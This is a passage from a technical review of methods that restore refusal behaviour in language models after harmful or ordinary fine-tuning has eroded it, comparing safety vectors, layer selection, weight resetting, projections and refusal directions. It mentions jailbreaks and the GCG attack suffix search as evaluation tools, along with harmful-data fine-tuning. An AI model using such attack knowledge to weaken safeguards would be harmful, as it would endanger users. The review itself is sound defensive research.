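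| Model | Harmful examples | No repair | RESTA | EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 100 | 82% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 500 | 90% | 85% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 | 1,000 | 89% | 92% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 | 100 | 97% | 90% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 | 500 | 95% | 97% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5 | 1,000 | 98% | 97% | 96% |

Both methods repaired the Llama model trained on 100 examples almost perfectly but failed nearly everywhere else. The datasets differ in content as well as size, so the number of examples may not be the only reason for the difference. Two of the researchers had also worked on EnchTable, which makes it less likely that they ran that method badly.

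Li and colleagues then tested whether one larger coefficient could serve all of a company's customers by applying RESTA to two Llama models, one trained on the 500 harmful examples and the other trained only to summarise conversations. As they raised the coefficient for both, the harmful model's unsafety score fell from 89.5% to 25.6%, but the summarising model's task score fell from 50.4% to 6.3%. A company that doesn't know which customers supplied harmful data therefore cannot choose a coefficient that suits both models.

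Their alternative, TRACE, trains the weight change that the company will add, instead of obtaining it by subtraction. It alternates between two training steps. The first continues a damaging fine-tuning run on a copy of the aligned model, using both harmful and ordinary examples. The second holds that copy fixed and trains a LoRA update to restore its refusals without hurting its performance on ordinary tasks. The update therefore has to work on models with varying amounts of damage. The company trains the update once and adds it at full strength to every customer's model.

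TRACE brought the unsafety score to 0% for all six models in the table. When Li and colleagues used TRACE's update instead of RESTA's safety vector in the two-customer test, RESTA reached an unsafety score of 2.2% and the summarising model kept a task score of 46.3%. RESTA's poor results therefore came largely from the vector, not just from the coefficient. However, training directly on refusals could cause over-refusal, and Li and colleagues leave finer judgements about which requests are safe to future work.

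*SafeGene* (2026) instead keeps one reusable safety update and recalibrates its coefficients for each task. Applying the update after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on four text classification tasks lowered the average attack success rate by 5 to 14 percentage points. In a separate check with a different judge, fine-tuning raised the number of successful attacks from 56 to 80 out of 2,400 attempts, and the safety update then lowered it to 11. Fine-tuning damaged safety far less here than in Li and colleagues' work, so the two results are not comparable.

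### Reasoning models

Wu and colleagues applied EnchTable to a 7B DeepSeek-R1 model, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Another team had trained it further on Japanese. EnchTable lowered its unsafety score on DangerousQA from 62.8% to 12.0%, well below the original DeepSeek model's 28.5%. Its scores on two Japanese language tests hardly changed. This is encouraging, but it covers one model and 200 English questions, and the language tests don't show whether the model could still solve long problems.

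Simple weight addition can badly damage a model's reasoning ability. *ReasonAny* (2026) merged a 14B DeepSeek reasoning model with a model trained for safety. Plain linear merging cut the GSM8K score from 86.4% to 50.6%, while the paper's own method kept it at 85.4%. Merging with a whole safety-trained model is a larger intervention than adding a safety vector, but the result is still a good reason to test repaired reasoning models on multi-step problems.

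How well a safety vector works may also depend on whether the user turns reasoning on. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a reasoning step using the same weights. Turning reasoning on raised the unsafety score at all four sizes tested, from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7B model and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the 8B model. The increase was statistically significant at the three smaller sizes. A safety vector that seems sufficient with reasoning off may therefore be too weak when it is on.

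Latif and colleagues also judged the reasoning separately from the final answer, because a model can write out harmful instructions in its reasoning, which users of open models can usually read, and then refuse. Wu and colleagues reported only one unsafety score for their Japanese model, so it is unclear whether the repair also made its reasoning safer.

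## Adding only part of the vector

A safety vector contains a change for every weight that the harmful training altered, and some of those changes have little to do with refusing. Adding all of them disturbs what the model learned in fine-tuning. In tests by Djuhera and colleagues, RESTA removed most of the models' gains from fine-tuning. In *CSULoRA* (2026), RESTA lowered the attack success rate to 5.2%, but the average score for following instructions also fell by 16.5 points.

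A smaller coefficient would reduce this damage, but it would also weaken the repair. Researchers have therefore tried to add only the part of the vector that restores refusals. Some select whole layers, some select individual weights, and others select certain directions within each weight matrix.

### Repairing selected layers

SafeMERGE, Djuhera and colleagues' method, works on LoRA updates and changes a layer only if fine-tuning seems to have damaged it. The user first fine-tunes the aligned model on harmful requests paired with refusals. This produces a second LoRA update, the safe update, which the user can reuse for every task. Djuhera and colleagues tried between 100 and 2,500 of these pairs and kept the update that gave the safest model.

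To find damaged layers, they use a similarity score from Safe LoRA, which is high when a layer's fine-tuning update lies mostly along the directions of the difference between the aligned model and the base model. If the score is below a threshold, they replace the layer's update with a weighted average:

merged update = α × fine-tuning update + (1 − α) × safe update

In SafeMERGE's main examples, α was 0.7 or 0.8, so a repaired layer kept most of its fine-tuning. SafeMERGE uses the alignment difference only to choose which layers to repair. The weights it adds to those layers come from new training on refusals, whereas RESTA's vector comes from reversing training on harmful answers.

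The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75. At these values, SafeMERGE changed 28 or 29 of the 64 matrices that LoRA had updated in the Llama models, and 34 of the 56 in the Qwen models. The table shows results for the models fine-tuned on GSM8K, with unsafety measured on DirectHarm.

| Model | GSM8K, fine-tuned | GSM8K, RESTA | GSM8K, SafeMERGE | Unsafety, original | Unsafety, fine-tuned | Unsafety, SafeMERGE |
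|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 27.4% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 5.0% | 27.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 78.2% | 74.2% | 78.5% | 11.3% | 28.3% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 70.1% | 60.7% | 72.9% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 8.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.0% | 56.3% | 78.4% | 14.2% | 22.1% | 10.1% |

The models kept nearly all of what they had learned, and three of them became safer than the original aligned models. Task scores also stayed within 0.7 points of their fine-tuned level in 12 further tests on telecommunications data.

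Choosing layers well cannot explain why a model becomes safer than the one it started from, so the model must have learned new refusals from the safe update. The comparison with RESTA therefore mixes the effects of which layers change and what the user adds to them. Putting the same kind of refusal examples into the fine-tuning data also worked well, giving Qwen-2.5 a GSM8K score of 77.8% and an unsafety score of 12.5%. The best evidence for selecting layers is that merging more of them, by raising the threshold, made the models safer but lowered their task scores. Merging only eight matrices was enough to reduce harmful answers substantially.

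Djuhera and colleagues also tried choosing layers by distance instead of direction. Llama 3.1's GSM8K score then fell to 42.1%, which they take as evidence that direction works better. But the model had scored 73.8% before any fine-tuning. Blending a safe update into some layers should not lower the score that much, so the choice of layers may not be the only cause.

The original SafeMERGE experiments did not measure over-refusal, which is a risk when the repair comes from training on refusals. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) applied SafeMERGE to five models specialised in medicine, law or finance. The share of harmless instructions the models refused rose by 11 to 19 percentage points. These figures come from a comparison with the researchers' own method, but increases this large would make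 a model noticeably less useful.

### Copying parts of an aligned model

SafeMERGE uses the weights of each layer to infer whether it needs repair. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested directly which parts of a network can transfer refusal behavior from one model to another. They copied selected weight matrices from an aligned model into its unaligned counterpart, which is the same as adding the full weight difference to those matrices and leaving the others unchanged.

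The experiments used two pairs of models. In the first, RealSafe-R1-7B is a DeepSeek reasoning model given safety training on about 15,000 examples, so subtracting the original DeepSeek model gives something close to a pure safety vector. In the second, the aligned model descends from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but was compared with Llama 3.1 8B, so the difference also contains Meta's chat training.

Each layer in these models has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. Zong and colleagues copied the attention weights alone, the MLP weights alone, and complete layers. They tested the resulting models on harmful prompts that the aligned model refused and the unaligned model answered. Their largest test for the RealSafe pair used 100 of these prompts and 100 harmless prompts chosen in a similar way to reveal over-refusal.

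| Weights copied from RealSafe | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| Everything in the first half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Everything in the second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |
| MLP weights in layers 8–11 only | 13 | 1 |

The MLP weights transferred far more refusals than the attention weights. These models have several times as many MLP weights as attention weights, so part of the gap may come from copying more of the aligned model. The MLP weights also transferred most of the over-refusal. The harmless prompts were unusually difficult, so the refusal rate of 33 in 100 on them would not apply to ordinary use.

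To find which MLP layers contributed most to refusals, Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers. They started from the unaligned model and repeatedly added whichever block of the vector gave the most refusals. In all six searches, across both model pairs and three sets of harmful prompts, they picked layers 8–11 first. But this block's lead was small. In the larger test, it produced 13 refusals by itself, compared with 11 for layers 20–23, so refusals are not confined to the middle of the network.

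Adding more aligned blocks sometimes reduced the number of refusals. In the larger test, refusals rose from 13 with one block to 64 with six, then fell to 61 with all seven. Some drops in the smaller tests were bigger. Adding the last block to the DeepSeek model reduced its refusals from 24 to 19 out of 30, and one addition to the Llama model reduced them from 8 to 4. Refusals dropped at some point in five of the six searches. A block's effect therefore seems to depend on which other blocks are already there, which is a problem for any method that assumes the effects of weight changes add up.

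Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the models' outputs were partly random. In another test, Zong and colleagues added the seven blocks to the DeepSeek model in three different orders. All three orders produce the same final model, yet it refused 3, 3 and 6 of the same 30 harmless prompts. The fall from 64 to 61 refusals is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, although the fall from 24 to 19 is harder to attribute to chance.

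*Beyond Parameter Arithmetic* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that refusals depend mostly on a few layers. It started with a merged model that had become safer and returned its layers to their earlier weights one at a time. Most of these reversals lowered the safety score, which suggests that many layers contributed to the improvement.

The layers that transfer refusals may also differ from those that need repair. In Djuhera and colleagues' models, LoRA had changed only attention matrices, so the MLPs still had exactly the aligned model's weights. The models had become less safe anyway, and changing the attention matrices again was enough to repair them. The copying experiments are therefore not a good reason to restrict a repair to the MLPs.

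### Resetting individual weights

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024), who are not the team behind EnchTable, select individual weights in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*. Their method, IRR ("identify, remove and recalibrate"), uses the safety vector to find harmful parts of the fine-tuning update and removes them, but never adds the vector to the model.

IRR first compares the sign of each change in the fine-tuning update with the sign of the same entry in the safety vector. If the signs differ, fine-tuning moved that weight away from safety, and the change becomes a candidate for removal. This test is weak on its own, because two unrelated updates would have opposite signs for about half of their weights.

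The next step estimates how important each candidate is for refusing. Wu and colleagues give the original aligned model harmful questions and measure how sensitive the probability of its refusals is to each weight:

importance of weight i = average of (∂ log p(refusal | question) / ∂θᵢ)²

This average estimates the weight's Fisher information. They then reset the most important candidates to their values in the aligned model, and the user chooses what percentage to reset.

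Suppose the fine-tuning update is (−0.2, 0.3, −0.1) and the safety vector is (0.4, 0.1, 0.2). The signs disagree on the first and third weights. If the first is much more important for refusing, IRR can reset only that weight, leaving an update of (0, 0.3, −0.1). RESTA with a coefficient of 0.5 would change all three weights, giving (0, 0.35, 0).

Resetting a weight may remove something needed for the task, so IRR adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. It uses a calculation from pruning, which means deleting weights to make a model smaller. The calculation requires some examples of the task, but eight examples worked about as well as 1,000.

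IRR uses only the signs of the safety vector, so the vector's length doesn't matter. This avoids one of RESTA's main difficulties, but the user still has to choose how many weights to reset. Wu and colleagues reset 60% of the candidates after training on mathematics, 10% after code and 80% after Chinese.

They tested fully fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat. On plain harmful questions, RESTA and IRR both reduced the average unsafety score from between 10% and 30% to at most 1.2%. The table therefore shows a harder test, which added jailbreaks (wording designed to get around refusals) to the harmful questions. The original aligned model had an unsafety score of 17.0% on this test.

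| Fine-tuned on | Unsafety, no repair | Unsafety, RESTA | Unsafety, IRR | Task, no repair | Task, RESTA | Task, IRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 64.8% | 23.0% | 20.4% | 43.1% | 41.9% | 42.9% |
| Code | 72.6% | 21.4% | 18.9% | 19.0% | 14.9% | 19.0% |
| Chinese | 43.8% | 11.1% | 14.7% | 36.9% | 33.0% | 37.1% |

IRR restored about as much safety as RESTA and lost almost no task performance. Wu and colleagues also varied the strength of both methods, and IRR kept more task performance than RESTA at safety levels close to the original model's. Its advantage therefore does not seem to come from a poor choice of coefficient for RESTA. When they chose the weights at random, or by importance without comparing signs, the models lost much more task performance. Leaving out the compensation step had a smaller effect.

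IRR returns weights to their aligned values instead of pushing them further, so it should be less likely than an added vector to cause over-refusal, though Wu and colleagues did not test this. With 64 task examples, IRR took 68 seconds to repair a LoRA model that had taken more than an hour and a half to fine-tune.

### Keeping only the main directions

A user can also divide a weight matrix by direction. Suppose a safety vector changes two outputs of a layer by (0.4, −0.2), where the first output affects refusals and the second affects the task. Adding only (0.4, 0) would change refusals without affecting the task. In a real model, no output is dedicated to refusals, so the user first has to find the combinations of outputs that affect them. LSSF, a method by Zhou and colleagues, tries to find these combinations by observing the aligned model as it refuses.

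The researchers begin with an ordinary safety vector. They then run 128 harmful requests and the aligned model's refusals through the aligned model. For each weight matrix W, they record the inputs X and the outputs WX, then rescale the outputs to make them comparable across texts.

Zhou and colleagues then apply singular value decomposition (SVD) to these outputs from the aligned model. SVD finds the directions along which the outputs vary and ranks them by a singular value σ, which measures how much the outputs vary along each one. They use the safety vector only after they have chosen which directions to keep.

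The number of directions to keep, called the rank, differs from matrix to matrix. To set it, they calculate each direction's share of the total:

pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

The method adds up the entropy terms −pᵢ log pᵢ, starting with the largest singular value, and stops when the sum exceeds a chosen fraction η of the total entropy. Suppose the shares pᵢ are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The first direction accounts for 31% of the entropy and the first two account for 71%, so with η = 0.5 the method keeps two. A rule based on the shares would keep only the first, which already holds 70%. The entropy rule therefore keeps more of the minor directions.

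If the columns of U are the directions kept, the repair is

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + coefficient × UUᵀ × safety vector

Multiplying by UUᵀ projects the safety vector onto these directions and removes the rest. In the two-output example, if only the aligned model's first output varied across harmful requests, the projection would turn (0.4, −0.2) into (0.4, 0). Zhou and colleagues' method can also give the leading directions extra weight.

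The LSSF experiments used models fine-tuned to classify news and Yahoo Answers questions, and to answer medical questions in Chinese. The training data also included harmful examples, which made this a harder test than repairing a model after harmless fine-tuning. The table gives unsafety scores on CATQA and task scores, which measure accuracy for the two classification tasks and overlap with reference answers for the medical task.

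| Model and task | Unsafety, no repair | Unsafety, RESTA | Unsafety, LSSF | Task, no repair | Task, RESTA | Task, LSSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, news | 81% | 8% | 7% | 91% | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5, Yahoo | 88% | 19% | 1% | 68% | 63% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5, medicine | 85% | 5% | 5% | 52% | 43% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1, news | 88% | 28% | 0% | 86% | 69% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1, Yahoo | 88% | 38% | 1% | 63% | 25% | 64% |
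| Llama 3.1, medicine | 88% | 3% | 1% | 53% | 27% | 50% |

LSSF restored safety almost completely and lowered the task score by at most three points. But RESTA was at a disadvantage, because Zhou and colleagues added its vector at full strength, twice the coefficient Bhardwaj and colleagues had used. The Llama model's drop to 25% on Yahoo questions suggests that the vector was too large. Projection also shortens a vector, so LSSF may have done better partly because it added less. Shrinking the whole vector to the length of the projected one before adding it would show how much the choice of directions contributed, but Zhou and colleagues do not report this test.

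Another of their experiments gives better evidence that projection removes unwanted changes. They trained Llama 3.1 to resist jailbreaks, which raised its rate of safe answers on one jailbreak test from 81% to 92%. The training also lowered its score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 68% to 20%, and its score for following precise instructions from 82% to 35%. When they projected this weight change and added it to the original model, the rate of safe answers was still 92%, and the other two scores stayed at their original levels.

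It is less clear why the projection works. Zhou and colleagues argue that the directions most active during refusals relate to safety and are separate from general ability. But refusals are ordinary English sentences, so many of the same directions are probably active when the model writes other text. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the directions active during refusals with those active on harmless requests, and their mathematical argument assumes that the changes harming general ability lie outside the main directions.

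They did not measure over-refusal either. The original Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers to 13% of the requests in AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, while the repaired models gave unsafe answers to at most 1%. The repair therefore went beyond restoring the original behaviour, and the models may also have started refusing some harmless requests.

### Writing a refusal direction into the weights

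SPECTRA, a method from Chhabra and colleagues, uses the kind of refusal direction that abliteration removes instead of a weight difference. This direction is a pattern in a model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing a text. SPECTRA takes the direction from the original aligned model and strengthens it in the fine-tuned one.

To find the direction, Chhabra and colleagues run the aligned model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. At each layer, and at several token positions, they average the activations for each group and subtract:

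r = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

Researchers test the candidate vectors on further prompts and look for one, r, that suppresses refusals when removed and causes them when added. The method therefore requires neither an unaligned counterpart nor a base model. But r is a list of activation values, one for each position in the model's internal state, so it cannot be added to a weight matrix the way a safety vector can.

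Chhabra and colleagues turn it into a weight change with the formula

W' = W + α r rᵀ W̃

where W is a weight matrix in the fine-tuned model and α sets the strength. W̃ is a version of W that keeps only the output directions most active on harmful prompts. They find these directions with an SVD of the layer's outputs, much as in LSSF, but they run the fine-tuned model instead of the aligned one. If Π is the projection onto these directions, then W̃ = ΠW.

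The effect on an input x follows by multiplication. Let h = Wx be the layer's output before the repair. The new output is

h' = W'x = h + α r (rᵀ Π h) = h + βr, where β = α rᵀ Π h

The repair therefore always moves the output along r, by an amount β that depends on the input. This amount is large when the output both lies within the directions active on harmful prompts and points along r, and close to zero otherwise.

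Suppose a layer has two outputs, r is (0.6, 0.8), Π keeps only the first output, and α is 0.1. A harmful prompt that produces (5, 1) gives β = 0.1 × 0.6 × 5 = 0.3, so the output changes to (5.18, 1.24). A harmless prompt that produces (0.5, 5) gives β = 0.03, so its output barely changes.

The algebra does not guarantee that real harmless prompts behave like the one in this example. In the models Chhabra and colleagues tested, Π kept between about half and three quarters of the possible directions, so it cannot exclude very much. They found that, at the last token of the prompt, the update acted much more strongly on harmful prompts than on harmless ones when r came from the aligned model, but was only weakly selective when r came from the fine-tuned model. The choice of r may therefore matter more than the projection. In a separate test on the medical Llama model without any projection,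 the aligned model's direction cut one attack's success rate from 31% to 4%, while the fine-tuned model's direction cut it to 25%.

The formula also shows that SPECTRA amplifies a signal that is already present. If fine-tuning had completely removed the refusal signal from a layer's output, β would be zero and the repair would do nothing. In the medical model, about three quarters of the signal remained.

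Chhabra and colleagues applied SPECTRA to public models built on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma 2 9B, changing at most two matrices in one layer of each model. The table shows attack success rates before and after the repair. GCG is an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a harmful request so that the model complies. Domain requests are harmful requests about the model's own field.

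| Model | Plain requests | GCG attack | Domain requests | Domain accuracy | Change in false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 0% → 0% | 31% → 6% | 29% → 12% | 77.5% → 77.5% | +0.2 points |
| Llama 2, law | 0% → 0% | 66% → 43% | 17% → 7% | 65.2% → 63.0% | −0.8 points |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% → 0% | 62% → 47% | 8% → 7% | 66.7% → 70.0% | +0.1 points |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 1% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 20% → 5% | 95.5% → 95.5% | +0.3 points |
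| Gemma 2, finance | 21% → 0% | 66% → 1% | 72% → 7% | 68.0% → 66.7% | +1.3 points |

The Gemma finance model is the clearest success, because it was the only one that often complied with plain harmful requests beforehand. It also lost the most performance, dropping five points on a test of yes-or-no questions. The Llama models already refused every plain request, so their results show greater resistance to attacks and to harmful questions in their field rather than restored refusals. SPECTRA helped the Llama finance model least.

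SPECTRA raised the refusal rate on 1,000 harmless Alpaca instructions by only 0.2 points on average, compared with 7.5 points for ROSI, another method that writes a refusal direction into the weights. Adding the direction to the activations on every input raised the rate by 94 points, making the models refuse almost everything. But the harmless prompts used to calculate r also came from Alpaca, so this was a favourable test for SPECTRA. Harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as a nurse asking about a lethal dose, would be a harder test.

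One similar repair, *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), puts a single refusal direction into a small adapter that the user can detach from the model. How well such repairs work will depend on how much of a model's refusal behaviour lies along one direction. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) replaced a damaged model's internal state at one layer with the undamaged model's, then repeated the test using only the main direction of the difference between the two states. In OLMo-2-13B, that direction alone recovered between 89% and 100% of the refusals produced by the full replacement. In the Llama and Yi models, it recovered at most 39%. Writing the direction back into the Llama model raised its refusal rate to 37% at best, compared with 92% before the damage.

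## Projecting the fine-tuning update onto the alignment difference

Hsu and colleagues' Safe LoRA shrinks the fine-tuning update in selected weight matrices, rather than adding anything to the fine-tuned model. The method is based on the assumption that changes along the directions in which alignment training moved the weights are safe, and that changes in other directions weaken refusals. The user needs the aligned model, the base model and the LoRA update, but no harmful prompts or further training.

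### How Safe LoRA works

For each weight matrix that LoRA changed, the user subtracts the base model's matrix from the aligned model's:

V = aligned weights − base weights

The user then needs a second matrix that keeps the part of an update lying along V's directions and removes the rest. The standard formula for such a matrix, an orthogonal projector, is

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Calculating it took Hsu and colleagues 2.17 seconds per layer. They replaced it with a formula that avoids the inverse and runs about 250 times faster:

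C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

Here ‖V‖ is the length of V, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The next step compares the update ΔW with its projected version CΔW:

similarity = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ × ‖CΔW‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two matrices. A similarity of 1 means that C leaves the update's direction unchanged, and a low value means that C changes it a lot. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, the user replaces ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, the user keeps ΔW.

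A LoRA update is a product BA, and C(BA) equals (CB)A, so the user only has to change B. The repaired update keeps its original rank and file format. Hsu and colleagues used a τ of 0.35 in one of their main experiments, but their released software defaults to 0.5, according to *CSULoRA*.

### A worked example

Suppose V has 0.5 and 0.05 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so alignment training changed the first output ten times as much as the second. The length of V is √(0.25 + 0.0025), or about 0.502. C then has 0.25 / 0.502 = 0.498 and 0.0025 / 0.502 = 0.005 on its diagonal.

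An update with the single column (0.01, 0.10) mostly changes the second output. Multiplying it by C gives (0.0050, 0.0005). The similarity between the two columns is about 0.20, below 0.35, so Safe LoRA uses the projected version. This shortens the update by 95%, from 0.100 to 0.005.

C multiplies each direction by σ² / ‖V‖, where σ is the singular value that measures how strongly V acts in that direction. An orthogonal projector would instead keep some directions whole and delete the others. In the example, C halved the update even in the direction that alignment training changed most.

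These multipliers also scale with V, so halving every entry of V halves them but leaves the similarity unchanged. The multipliers add up to ‖V‖. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with typical entries of 0.001, ‖V‖ is about 4, so the average multiplier is only 0.001. The formula therefore nearly deletes an update unless it lies mainly along V's few strongest directions, where the multiplier can exceed 1 and enlarge the update.

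By the same algebra, the similarity test misses two kinds of update. If the update in the example had been (0, 0.10), C would have shrunk it to (0, 0.0005) without changing its direction, so the similarity would have been exactly 1. Safe LoRA would therefore leave the update unchanged, even though it lies entirely in the direction that alignment training barely changed. The test also ignores the sign of a change. An update equal to −0.5V would undo half of the alignment training, yet its similarity is 0.995. IRR, which resets individual weights, compares signs and would mark every entry of such an update as a candidate for removal.

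Real updates spread over thousands of directions, so neither extreme is likely to occur in pure form. But the similarity score measures danger less directly than the assumption behind the method implies.

### Why the exact formula should do nothing

If V is square and invertible, the exact projector simplifies to

V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every update unchanged. In the example, both diagonal entries of V are nonzero, so some combination of V's columns can produce any update at all. The projector has nothing to remove, and the similarity is always 1.

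Hsu and colleagues compared the two formulas on Llama-2-7B-Chat, changing its query and value matrices, which are square. The difference between two fully trained square matrices is almost always invertible, so the exact formula should have left the harmful model as it was, with a mean harmfulness score of 4.66 out of 5. But they report a score of 1.18 with the exact formula and 1.055 with the fast one. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades ordinary answers from 1 to 10, the exact formula scored 5.96 and the fast one 6.34.

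The matrix they calculated therefore cannot have been the identity. The paper does not explain how they computed the inverse, but rounding errors are a plausible cause. Multiplying Vᵀ by V squares the singular values, so if those of V range from 1 to 0.001, those of VᵀV range from 1 to 0.000001. Inverting such a matrix at limited precision can produce large errors. Software that treats very small singular values as zero would also give a different result, because it would remove the corresponding directions. Comparing the computed matrix with the identity would show what happened.

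The formula fails differently when V is a low-rank difference, such as one from an unaligned counterpart trained with LoRA, because VᵀV then has no inverse. The pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse, solves this, and the projector then does remove some directions. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) writes its projector in the same exact form and cites the pseudoinverse. It looks for damaged layers by measuring the distance between each layer's update and its projection, but that distance should be zero in every layer if V is invertible. When *CSULoRA* tested the pruning method, it lowered one model's attack success rate only from 61% to 52% and raised another's from 49% to 50%. These weak results would be consistent with ranking layers by rounding error, though the software may calculate the projector differently.

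### Results after purely harmful training

Hsu and colleagues first fine-tuned models on 100 harmful examples and applied the fast formula to every updated matrix, without using the similarity test to select matrices. Attack success here is the share of answers that contain no phrase from a list of refusal phrases.

| Model and training | MT-Bench, original | MT-Bench, fine-tuned | MT-Bench, Safe LoRA | Attack success, original | Attack success, fine-tuned | Attack success, Safe LoRA |
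|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, LoRA | 6.31 | 4.54 | 6.34 | 3.03% | 95.76% | 3.03% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, full fine-tuning | 6.31 | 4.33 | 6.40 | 3.03% | 95.45% | 3.03% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LoRA | 5.18 | 5.85 | 5.05 | 7.27% | 94.85% | 6.36% |

Every repaired model ended up close to the original on both measures. With Llama 2, this looks like a recovery of general ability, because the harmful training had lowered the MT-Bench score. With Llama 3, the same training had raised the score from 5.18 to 5.85, and Safe LoRA removed that gain too. These results are consistent with the fast formula having deleted nearly all of the update.

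### Results on dialogue summaries

A better test mixes harmful examples with training data for a skill worth keeping. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned models on the 100 harmful examples plus 1,000 dialogues paired with summaries. Rouge-1 measures how many words a model's summary shares with a reference summary.

| Model | Rouge, original | Rouge, fine-tuned | Rouge, Safe LoRA | Attack success, original | Attack success, fine-tuned | Attack success, Safe LoRA |
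|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 34% | 50.66% | 49.79% | 3.03% | 45.45% | 8.79% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 28.66% | 49.37% | 49.04% | 6.36% | 20.61% | 10.30% |
| Gemma | 32.38% | 49.95% | 46.49% | 2.12% | 93.33% | 32.42% |

(The paper gives the original Llama 3 model's attack success rate as 7.27% in one table and 6.36% in another, a difference of three answers out of 330.)

For Llama 2, a threshold of 0.35 selected seven of the 64 updated matrices. Projecting them reversed 86% of the rise in attack success and lowered the Rouge score by less than one point. The other 57 matrices kept their full updates, which explains how the model could still summarise. Since the formula nearly deletes most updates, simply setting the update to zero in the same seven matrices might have worked as well. Hsu and colleagues do not report that test, or one with seven matrices chosen at random.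 The result is therefore good evidence that a few matrices can account for much of the harm, but weak evidence that V's directions separate harmful changes from useful ones.

Llama 3 needed projection in about 35% of its matrices and recovered less. Hsu and colleagues suggest that its weaker alignment makes V a less effective guide. When they trained it on summaries alone, Safe LoRA lowered its attack success rate only from 7.27% to 6.97% and reduced its Rouge score by 1.4 points. Gemma did worst, still complying with about a third of harmful requests and losing a fifth of its improvement in summarising.

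The right number of matrices also depended on the training data. With 10%, 30% and 50% harmful examples, Hsu and colleagues projected 7, 18 and 34 matrices of the Llama 2 model. After the repair, attack success was between 9% and 12%, and Rouge stayed near 49%. A company that cannot inspect its customers' data would therefore have trouble choosing this number, as it would with RESTA's coefficient. Results also seem to vary between runs. The unrepaired model with 10% harmful data had an attack success rate of 18% in this experiment, compared with 45% in the main experiment on almost the same mixture.

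Adding ten safety examples to the summarization training data worked nearly as well as Safe LoRA for Llama 2, with an attack success rate of 10.30%, and slightly better for Llama 3, with 8.48%. Ten were far too few for Alpaca, which has about 50,000 examples. The attack success rate was still 80% with them, while Safe LoRA reduced it from 87% to 7%.

### Later tests of Safe LoRA

Other researchers have since used Safe LoRA as a baseline, with mixed results. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, fine-tuned three models on GSM8K with 10% unsafe examples and used a classifier to judge the models' answers to harmful prompts.

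| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, fine-tuned | GSM8K, Safe LoRA | Unsafety, original | Unsafety, fine-tuned | Unsafety, Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 13.8% | 23.8% | 23.6% | 2.4% | 56.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 49.0% | 66.4% | 50.4% | 4.8% | 30.0% | 10.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 77.2% | 69.8% | 77.0% | 2.0% | 50.0% | 6.0% |

The Llama model kept its new skill and most of its unsafe behaviour, while the Qwen model lost most of both. Fine-tuning had made Gemma worse at mathematics, and Safe LoRA returned it almost exactly to its original score. These results make sense if Safe LoRA nearly deletes the updates it projects and leaves the others alone, so that the outcome depends on how many matrices fall below the threshold. When the Llama training data contained no unsafe examples, the model scored the same on both measures with and without Safe LoRA, which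 suggests that no matrix fell below the threshold.

Classification tasks allowed a better compromise between these extremes. On SST-2, which tests whether a model can identify favourable film reviews, Safe LoRA lowered the fine-tuned Llama 2's unsafety score from 48.0% to 11.2% and its accuracy from 94.5% to 89.2%. Accuracy before fine-tuning was only 28.9%, so the model kept most of its improvement.

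The threshold causes another problem when someone fine-tunes a model several times in a row. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) applied Safe LoRA to such sequences with τ set to 0.5, and on one Mistral sequence also raised it as high as 1.0, where almost every matrix qualifies for projection. It notes that each later update was learned on top of unprojected weights. Projecting afterwards therefore puts those updates on a different model from the one they were trained for.

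### Averaging the models before and after fine-tuning

A user can also shrink the whole update by the same amount, which requires neither a base model nor a threshold. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, took a weighted average of the aligned model and the fine-tuned one:

(1 − λ) × aligned model + λ × fine-tuned model = aligned model + λ × fine-tuning update

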